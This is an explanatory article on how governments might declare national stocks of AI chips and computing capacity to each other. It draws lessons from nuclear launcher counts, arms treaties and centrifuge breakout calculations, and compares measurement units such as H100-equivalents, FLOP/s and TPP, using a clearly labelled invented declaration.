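# Declaring national stocks of AI chips and computing capacity

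## AI chips, computing capacity and declarations between states

A declaration of AI computing capacity would be a statement in which one government tells others how many AI chips its country holds, or how many calculations per second those chips could perform together. As far as public records show, no government has yet given a rival such a statement. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged counts of missile launchers, and each could partly infer the other's capabilities from its count. The same approach seems suited to AI because AI depends on specialised hardware. A few companies make that hardware, their customers install it in large buildings with heavy power supplies, and inspectors could in principle count it on site.

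### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI models need this because they consist mostly of long tables of numbers, called weights, which the chip has to multiply and add. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei designs a series called Ascend. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on the industry, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the leading chips, whichever company designed them. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain, since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release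 in 2022.

Companies use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. The chips process a huge body of text or images, compare the model's predictions with the actual data, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this process often for weeks. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages of inference. The chips first process the user's whole input in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. They then produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the stored results for each new token. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. In the second stage, memory usually limits the chips' speed more than arithmetic does, so the number of people they can serve depends only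 partly on how fast they calculate.

The same chips can be used for research and training or for inference, and their owner decides the split. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its chips for research and training in 2025 and half for inference, which served around one billion users. The share for research and training had been higher a year earlier, but an outside count of OpenAI's chips would not have shown the change.

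### Work and rate

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a multiplication, addition or other basic step on numbers stored in a format that can hold fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a rate, such as the capacity of a stock of chips. The units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but writers often confuse them because the abbreviations look alike.

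Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates for two OpenAI models: about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much, to train GPT-4. The H100, for its part, has a peak rate on paper of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Multiplying the rate by the number of seconds in 30 days gives the work that one chip could do in a month:

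1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 2,592,000 s ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Running at its peak 8-bit rate for a month, one H100 would do a little more than twice the computation used to train GPT-2, and about 4,100 would match the computation used to train GPT-4. The real number of chips needed would be higher, because chips do not sustain their peak rate in practice (the share they achieve is their utilisation) and developers do not always train at the lowest precision available. A chip's rate roughly halves each time the precision of the numbers doubles.

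### The size of the world's stock

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. The full 20 million would have a combined peak 8-bit rate of about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s.

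By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by then, so the average chip had about the capacity of one H100. But individual chips differed widely. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the capacity, so two countries with the same number of chips could have quite different amounts of computing power.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's total capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times over the latest year of data. Extrapolating that pace beyond December 2025 would put the stock above 30 million H100e by the middle of 2026. According to the customs records and production data summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

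All of these totals are estimates. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on earnings reports, company statements, analysts' figures and press coverage. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. The data cover only the five largest designers and do not subtract retired chips, because Epoch AI reasons that older chips make up a small part of a stock growing this quickly. The published totals also change over time. When Epoch AI opened the database in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100e.

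Estimates for a single country are even less certain, especially when that country has reason to hide some of its chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e. One analyst added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, while another estimated the total from the computing power Chinese models would need for training and use, and they compared results only afterwards. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The top of that range would exceed all the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025, so the real uncertainty must be narrower, though it is still wide. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly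 a third of China's total, which implies a total near 2 million. ChinaTalk's figure may be higher partly because it includes chips that Chinese users reach remotely in other countries.

### Declarations, limits and verification

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate chip stocks from the outside, using indirect evidence. A declaration comes from the state that holds the chips, which knows more about them than any outsider but may also have reasons to misstate the figure. In its simplest form, a declaration gives the state's holdings on a certain date and commits it to nothing further, so the state can still buy as many chips as it likes afterwards.

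A limit restricts how much computing capacity a state may hold. A state might promise to hold no more than two million H100 equivalents (H100e), and the promise would bind it even if it never published its stock. In practice, limits and declarations tend to go together, because without a declared count a rival has little basis for judging whether the state is complying.

Verification is the checking of a declaration or limit by someone other than the state that made it. Inspectors might visit data centres or search satellite images for their power lines and cooling equipment. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses a newer possibility, technical methods that help a regulator locate a given chip. American policymakers want these methods for enforcing export controls, since by one estimate smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A rival could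 in theory use something similar to confirm that declared chips are where their owner says they are. Finding undeclared chips is harder, and checkers would again have to infer their presence from traces such as power lines.

The closest thing to a declaration today comes from a company. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in units of electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Readers have to estimate what these figures mean in chips. Epoch AI converts the last one to about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If a state declared only gigawatts, or only a number of chips, its rival would have to make a similar conversion.

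### What a confidence-building measure is for

Diplomats would class a declaration alone as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to lower the risk that rivals misjudge each other, usually without limiting arms. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to notify one another at least 21 days before military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. This gave governments a way to tell an exercise from the start of an invasion, though the Act did not limit the size of their armies.

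With AI chips, the misjudgement would develop more slowly and would show up in budgets. Suppose a government knows only that its rival has between one and four million H100e. Its planners may prepare for four million and buy accordingly, and the rival may see the purchases and buy more in turn. A declaration of two million would remove the reason for some of that buying if the planners believed it. If they suspected that the true figure was higher, they would keep planning for four million. Even an accurate declaration that they believed would carry a risk, because it could reveal a gap they had not previously feared.

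### An invented example

The document below is invented, as are both of the states in it. It shows roughly what one page of declaration might contain.

*INVENTED EXAMPLE*

*Declaration of AI computing capacity by the Republic of Norland to the Republic of Sudmark. Holdings on 31 December 2026; delivered 1 March 2027.*

| Chip type | Number | H100e per chip | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 400,000 | 1.0 | 400,000 |
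| Nvidia GB200 | 200,000 | 2.5 | 500,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Norland D-2 (domestic) | 300,000 | 0.4 | 120,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,250,000 |

*Total peak rate: about 2.5 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second.*

*Included: AI chips installed and under power in data centres on the territory of Norland, whoever owns them.*

*Excluded: chips in storage or in transit; sites with fewer than 1,000 chips; chips in other countries that Norland's companies rent; sites of the armed forces and intelligence services.*

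*Norland accepts no limit on its holdings and offers no inspections under this declaration. It will deliver the next declaration on 1 March 2028.*

The TPUv7 ratio is the one Epoch AI uses. The GB200 ratio is based on the 4-bit rate that Epoch AI lists for a rack of 72 of these chips, halved to give the 8-bit rate. The D-2 and the country that makes it are fictional.

An official in Sudmark could check the multiplication in a minute but could not check the second column. The D-2 makes up 30% of Norland's chips but just under 10% of its capacity, so a declaration in units alone would make Norland's domestic industry look much larger than a declaration of capacity would. Norland also reports only chips under power, which could leave out a significant share of its stock. In Epoch AI's world figures, the difference between chips sold and chips running was about a fifth of the total at the end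 of 2025. Norland could also move much of its capacity to military sites, or rent it abroad, and still submit a declaration in which every number was true.

### What the rival would want to know

Suppose, though, that Norland filled in the page honestly and excluded little. Sudmark's government would want to use the declared figure of 1.25 million H100e to work out what kind of AI models Norland could build and how many AI systems it could keep running at once. The figure is of some help with both. Epoch AI estimates that a single company with one million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sudmark fears what Norland might build next, with methods that aren't on the page. That leaves open whether Sudmark could learn from this figure what a nuclear power once learned from its rival's launcher count, and whether the answer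 would still hold when the next declaration arrived.

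## How launcher counts worked in nuclear arms control

A launcher is the equipment that holds and fires a missile, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. American and Soviet negotiators made launchers their basic unit of counting when they first limited long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, and a version of their method remained in use until the last treaty between Washington and Moscow expired in February 2026. Over that time, the two sides went from counting each other's launchers by satellite to declaring their own, and later to showing inspectors how many warheads a given missile carried. They made most of these changes because counting launchers alone had left out something important.

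### SALT I: a count from above

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first limits on long-range missiles in May 1972, in an Interim Agreement usually known as SALT I. The agreement was a freeze, under which neither government would start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles able to reach one country from the other) after 1 July 1972, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). The text doesn't give the number of existing launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts them at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. The two governments agreed on numerical limits only for submarines. The United States could go from 656 launch tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if each retired an older launcher for every one it added.

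The Soviet Union therefore never declared its silos in the agreement. It traditionally gave out virtually no information about its own forces (Norris and Cochran, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, 1997). American satellites photographed the silos instead. In the 1950s, before they had such pictures, American officials had wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles.

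The agreement called this kind of checking "national technical means of verification". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that both governments promised not to interfere with it or deliberately conceal anything, and that neither sent inspectors. The freeze could work without a Soviet declaration of silos because the Americans could count the silos themselves.

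### Why launchers

Both governments worried more about warheads and the missiles that carry them than about launchers, but launchers are harder to hide. Several warheads can fit under the nose cone of one missile, where satellites cannot see them, and a missile can be stored in a warehouse. A silo is a deep concrete shaft at a fixed place, and builders have to dig it in the open over many months. A missile submarine is also hard to hide while it is under construction or in port.

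A count of launchers could replace a count of missiles only if each launcher had one missile. The second agreement, SALT II, turned that assumption into a legal requirement. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT II Text* (1979), both sides agree to deploy one missile at each ICBM launcher, store no surplus missiles at launch sites, develop no rapid reload systems, and build no shelters over silos that would block satellites' view of them. The assumption was still not perfectly safe. Norris and Cochran write that the Soviet military apparently practised reloading some silos but was unlikely to manage this during a nuclear war.

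### SALT II: the first agreed numbers

The two governments first agreed on a data base of their forces on 18 June 1979, when they signed SALT II. One document set out both sides' holdings as of 1 November 1978, and each side separately declared what it had on the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces all of these figures, and the main ones are below. MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, are warheads carried on one missile that can strike different targets.

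| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |

In November 1978 the United States had 2,284 launchers and bombers, and the Soviet Union had 2,504. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 at first and 2,250 from the start of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250. Each side also accepted a lower ceiling on the combined number of launchers for missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives this ceiling as 1,320.

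The Soviet columns show why the negotiators wanted categories as well as a total. Over seven and a half months, the Soviet Union neither gained nor lost a launcher, but it put missiles with MIRVs into 32 more ICBM launchers and 16 more submarine launchers, a change that a declaration of launchers alone would not have shown.

The two sides also agreed to keep the data base current by each reporting changes at every regular session of a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments largely kept to it for several years. Norris and Cochran record that in 1985 the White House took a missile submarine out of service to stay under the treaty's ceiling. President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new type of ICBM, exceeding the permitted number of launchers and bombers, and encrypting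 data from missile tests.

### Counting rules, and one attribution worked through

Satellite images could show where silos were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules, which set what each visible object would count as. Under SALT II, if a side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, whatever it actually carried. The treaty also counted launchers by type. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, every ICBM launcher counted as one for missiles with MIRVs, because American analysts could not reliably tell the silos there apart.

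The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) went further and attributed a number of warheads to each missile type. The Soviet SS-18 makes a convenient example. It was a heavy ICBM, and Norris and Cochran count 308 of them at full deployment. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian institute, every heavy ICBM counted as ten warheads. The sum is then short:

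308 missiles × 10 warheads attributed to each = 3,080 warheads

Suppose 30 of these 308 missiles (an invented number) had carried one large warhead each. The true total would have been 278 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 2,810, but the treaty total would still have been 3,080. The Russian institute confirms that some heavy missiles did carry a single warhead, so the official figures partly reflected the counting rule. On 1 January 1997 Russia had 762 land-based missile systems, which counted as 3,700 warheads.

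A convention could also set the warhead number too low. SALT II listed the American Trident C-4 submarine missile with seven warheads because that was the most it had released in flight tests up to May 1979. Its designers had built it for eight, and Norris and Cochran explain that the figure would have been eight if simulated releases had counted.

These errors were tolerable in a treaty because both sides could work out the same total from the same visible objects without opening a missile. But anyone who wanted to know how much damage the other side could do still had to correct that total with intelligence about the actual loads.

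### What the launcher count missed

Missiles with multiple warheads did the most to make launcher counts a poor measure of firepower. SALT I froze launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides could add firepower by replacing the missiles in existing silos and submarines with ones that carried more warheads. The Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles in the 1972 figures and 2,348 in the data base of November 1978. Norris and Cochran estimate that its strategic warheads rose from 2,550 to about 5,500 over almost the same period. Their estimate includes bomber weapons and partly assumes that missiles carried as many warheads as they could, so the true increase may have been smaller. But the Pentagon's unclassified estimate for January 1979 was 5,000, still about twice Norris and Cochran's figure for 1972.

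A country could also lead in launchers while having fewer warheads. In the 1978 data base, the Soviet Union had about 10% more launchers and bombers than the United States. Pentagon estimates for two months later put the United States at 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union at 5,000.

Estimates of American warheads based on launcher counts could be off by thousands. In 1978 the United States had 550 launchers for the Minuteman III and 496 for the Poseidon, a submarine missile. It had tested the Minuteman III with as many as seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. It had tested the Poseidon with fourteen, but the average deployed load was probably nine. At the deployed loads, these 1,046 launchers held about 6,100 warheads. At the tested maximum they would have held about 10,800. In SALT II the United States reduced the uncertainty about the Minuteman III by promising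 to put no more than three warheads on each missile while the treaty lasted.

Each missile counted as one launcher, although warheads varied widely in explosive power. The American Titan II carried one warhead of 9 megatons, while the first version of the Minuteman III carried up to three of 170 kilotons each, about half a megaton in all. The Soviet Union had an advantage in very large missiles, and in 1972 the Americans failed to get it to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. By 1979 the two sides had agreed on a definition based on launch weight and throw-weight (the weight of a missile's warheads, the equipment that releases them and any decoys).

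Mobile missiles caused a different problem because a launcher could move after a satellite had found it. In 1972 the American delegation withdrew its proposal to ban land-based mobile launchers and announced that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the aims of the agreement, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union. By mid-1996, Russia had deployed 351 truck-mounted SS-25 missiles at ten bases, according to Norris and Cochran.

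The governments also argued about which aircraft to count. American critics feared that the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, but Soviet negotiators kept it out of SALT II. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, instead gave President Carter a written statement about the aircraft and separately confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. For this one weapon, the Americans accepted a limit on the rate of production because they could not get a limit on the stock. The United States had a similar exception for its FB-111A, which was part of its nuclear war plans but not counted in the SALT totals. The totals did include several hundred American B-52s that were in storage in Arizona and could not have flown a mission.

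### New START: lists, inspections and silence

By the time the New START treaty entered into force in 2011, the two sides were willing to show each other more. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and visiting inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could count them. Bombers still followed an older rule that counted each as one warhead, however many it could carry.

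The arrangement needed constant cooperation and failed in stages. The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, then extended the treaty by five years in February 2021. On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty's data exchanges and inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but US inspectors could no longer check the warheads on individual missiles.

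The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Later that month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations on a replacement.

The end of the exchanges matters for any plan to declare AI chips because Russia stopped supplying the data when relations were at their worst and Washington would have valued them most. American satellites could still photograph silos, much as they had in 1972, but the United States lost the detail that satellites could not supply.

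### Counting machines that make the weapon

Nuclear inspectors count uranium centrifuges as well as the silos and submarines that hold existing weapons. Centrifuges make the material that a weapon needs by spinning uranium gas at high speed, which separates the useful isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. Passing the gas through long chains of centrifuges raises the share of uranium-235. A few percent is enough for most power reactors, while a bomb typically needs around 90%.

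From a declared number of centrifuges, analysts can calculate a breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb if it decided to do so. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each one does in a year)

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran was allowed to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. An IR-1 performs roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year. Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

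5,000 SWU ÷ (5,060 × 0.9 SWU per year) ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

This is close to the estimate of about one year that American officials gave at the time, although they also had to account for the uranium Iran already had and centrifuges it might reinstall.

The answer depends heavily on the starting material. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work, so a state that already had enough reactor-grade uranium would need only about 1,500 SWU more. The same 5,060 centrifuges could do that in around four months. The negotiators therefore limited Iran's centrifuges and also capped its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. They also restricted the use of newer centrifuge models, which do several times as much work as an IR-1.

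An AI chip looks more like a centrifuge than a missile launcher. It does work at a certain rate, and a state can put that work to civilian or military use. The breakout calculation carries over almost term by term:

training time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × peak rate of each × utilisation)

Some advocates of an international halt to advanced AI already treat chips this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would locate existing chips and track new ones.

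The comparison is weakest in the top of the fraction, the amount of work required. Physics fixes how much work it takes to enrich a kilogram of uranium, and the amount of uranium a bomb needs stays about the same from year to year. There is no agreed amount of computation at which an AI system becomes dangerous to a rival, and better training methods can lower that amount without anyone adding a chip. A state can also start from a model that it or someone else has already trained, which would put it in a similar position to a country with a stock of reactor-grade uranium, where much of the work is already done. But inspectors cannot weigh a model as they can uranium, and a copy fits on a few hard drives.

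Chips also resemble launchers in some ways. A centrifuge is no longer needed once the bomb is built, but a finished model needs chips for as long as anyone uses it, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Sudmark should therefore treat the declared chips as centrifuges when estimating what Norland could build, and more like launchers when estimating how many AI systems Norland could keep running. As with launchers, one chip may carry a much bigger load than another.

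### Six tests for a declared count

The history of counting launchers and centrifuges suggests six questions to ask about any count that one state declares to another. Launcher counts were satisfactory on most of them, and the two sides spent decades fixing the remaining problems.

1. Can anyone count it? Two governments have to agree on what makes up one unit, including in the awkward cases. The United States had 177 old launchers for its Atlas and Titan I missiles, partly dismantled and no longer in service, and SALT II needed a special clause to leave them out.

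2. Can outsiders see it? Where they cannot, a declaration rests on trust, unless the state makes the difference visible. In SALT II the Soviet Union promised to alter 31 bombers that it used as tankers, so that American observers could see that they were unable to carry out a bombing mission.

3. Does it change slowly? The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers in 1972 and still had 1,054 in June 1979. A planner could have used a seven-year-old figure without any error. For comparison, the world's capacity in AI chips more than doubled in the latest year of data.

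4. Does the state control it? American and Soviet launchers belonged to the armed forces, so each government could answer for its own. Their allies were another matter. In 1972 the Soviet delegation wanted to count British and French missile submarines towards the Western total, at up to 50 submarines with up to 800 launchers for the United States and its allies together, and the Americans refused. With AI chips this problem would start at home, since private companies own most of them and rent many out to foreigners.

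5. Does it predict the capability that matters? Launchers failed here when multiple warheads arrived, because the count stayed level while firepower grew. Centrifuges do better, but only for an inspector who also knows the model of the machine and how much enriched uranium the state already has.

6. Do both sides read it alike? The two delegations in 1972 had the same missiles in front of them and could not agree which were heavy. Seven years later they agreed on how many bombers each side had only because they had left the Backfire out. Two governments that wanted to exchange figures for AI chips would have to settle a similar question first, whether to count chips or operations per second.

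## Chips, operations per second and H100-equivalents as units

Two governments could compare their AI chips by counting them, adding up their speeds, expressing that total as a number of Nvidia H100s, or using the measure in US export rules. For the same stocks, these methods can give results different enough to change how far ahead one country appears to be.

### Four units

The simplest unit is the chip itself. If n₁ is the number of chips of one type, n₂ of another, and so on, then:

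number of chips = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …

A declaration that counts chips has to define "chip", which can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. Epoch AI notes in a report on Huawei that Nvidia announced a rack of its Rubin chips in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. A government that switched from counting packages to counting dies could double its declared stock of two-die chips without buying anything. The two governments would also have to agree on which processors count as AI chips. For example, Huawei's Ascend 950PR has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a card also used in workstations.

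A total of peak operations per second takes speed into account. Each type's number is multiplied by its peak rate, r:

total peak rate = (n₁ × r₁) + (n₂ × r₂) + (n₃ × r₃) + …

All the rates have to be at the same precision, meaning the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. They should also be "dense" rates, which apply when the chip processes every number in a table. Chip makers often advertise a rate twice as high, which applies when half the numbers in the table are zeros that the chip can skip.

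H100-equivalents divide this total by the H100's own rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) specifies dense 8-bit rates, so for each type of chip:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit rate of each ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s

Epoch AI compares chips that don't support 8-bit numbers with the H100 by their 16-bit rates. The H100's 16-bit rate is 989 trillion operations per second. A total in H100-equivalents is easier to picture than a number with 21 zeros, but it contains no extra information about the chips.

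The US Commerce Department uses a fourth measure, total processing performance (TPP), to help decide which chips need an export licence. For one chip:

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100's total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits. The results are close because the rate halves when the number of bits doubles, so a manufacturer gains little by choosing which precision to quote. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The main threshold in the US export rules of October 2023 was 4,800. American officials wrote the formula for single chips, but a government could multiply the TPP of each type of chip by the number it holds and declare the sum.

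TPP and H100e give similar comparisons for older chips but can differ for newer ones. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, according to Epoch AI. That gives a TPP of 40,000 at 16 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, or 2.5 and 3.4 times the H100's. A government with B300s could make its total peak rate look more than five times as large by reporting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones.

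The table compares five chips. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. Most of the rates and bandwidths come from Blablová and Rahman. The H20's rate is calculated from ChinaTalk's conversion, and its bandwidth comes from Nvidia's specification.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP at 16 bits | H100e, from 16-bit rate | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
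|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

### When the count and the capacity part ways

A count of chips understates growth when buyers are moving to faster models. Broadcom, an American company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because a larger share of the chips were faster models, which raised the average TPU from roughly 2.1 H100e to 2.5. A rival who knew only the number of chips would have underestimated the increase in capacity by about a third.

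The unit matters even more when the two sides use different suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. Chinese officials could correctly quote the first ratio and American officials the second.

Memory bandwidth gives yet another ratio. Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make in 2026 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most leading AI chips use. In that scenario, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in computing power but only 71 times in memory bandwidth. Huawei would be far behind on either measure, but between closer rivals the choice of measure could decide which country seemed to be ahead.

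### The H20

Nvidia's H20 shows why comparisons of chips should include memory bandwidth. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. A year later, the United States set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance, which covered those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. It has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance but more memory bandwidth.

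ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. The conversion is:

1,495,352 chips × 0.1496 ≈ 223,700 H100e

By ChinaTalk's figures, the H20 accounts for about three quarters of the AI chips that China bought legally from abroad, but just under half of their capacity in H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for running finished models. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100e.

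A simplified example shows how a chip with so little arithmetic performance can come out ahead. Take an invented model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, so that the whole model takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. Dividing each chip's bandwidth by that amount gives its maximum speed:

H100: 3,300 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes ≈ 47 tokens per second

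H20: 4,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes ≈ 57 tokens per second

Arithmetic is hardly a constraint at this point. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H100 would use around 0.3% of its peak 8-bit rate.

Companies rarely serve one user at a time, though. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of many users, so more users add arithmetic but no more reading of the weights. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 2,100 tokens per second, which is 37 users at full speed. The H100 overtakes it at around 45 users and can reach about 14,000 tokens per second. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip also has to read each user's stored results from memory. Which chip is better therefore depends on how its owner runs the service, which a declaration of hardware would not include.

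Epoch AI says in the notes to its data that conversions into H100-equivalents are approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic usually limits speed more than memory does. It has since developed an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Suppose the fictional Norland replaced its 400,000 H100s with 400,000 H20s. It would still have a million chips, but its declared capacity would fall from 1.25 million H100e to about 910,000. Sudmark might conclude that Norland had become weaker, although Norland might now be able to run more AI systems. If a treaty limited both countries' H100e, each would have a reason to make this swap, much as both superpowers put more warheads on their missiles when SALT I froze the number of launchers.

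### China's published total

China already publishes a national figure for AI computing capacity, though for its own planning rather than as a declaration to a rival. Its National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this is 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second.

The precision is easy to lose on the way to a foreign reader. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, included it in its account of the agency's full report in June 2026, where the total appears as 16-bit (FP16). The English summary in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) has the same total without the precision. So does Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, a Chinese newspaper article about a separate official survey. Someone who had only one of these would have to guess, and the guess would determine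 the answer:

| If the total referred to | H100's peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | China's total in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 0.80 million |
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 1.61 million |
| 32-bit operations, on the chip's matrix units | about 495 | 3.2 million |
| 32-bit operations, on its ordinary units | about 67 | 23.7 million |

The H100 has two entries for 32-bit operations because its fast matrix units, which do most of the computation in AI, handle 32-bit numbers only in a shortened format. Its ordinary units use the full numbers but are much slower. The figure in the last row can't be right, because it would exceed all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The other three figures all look plausible at first, and the highest is four times the lowest.

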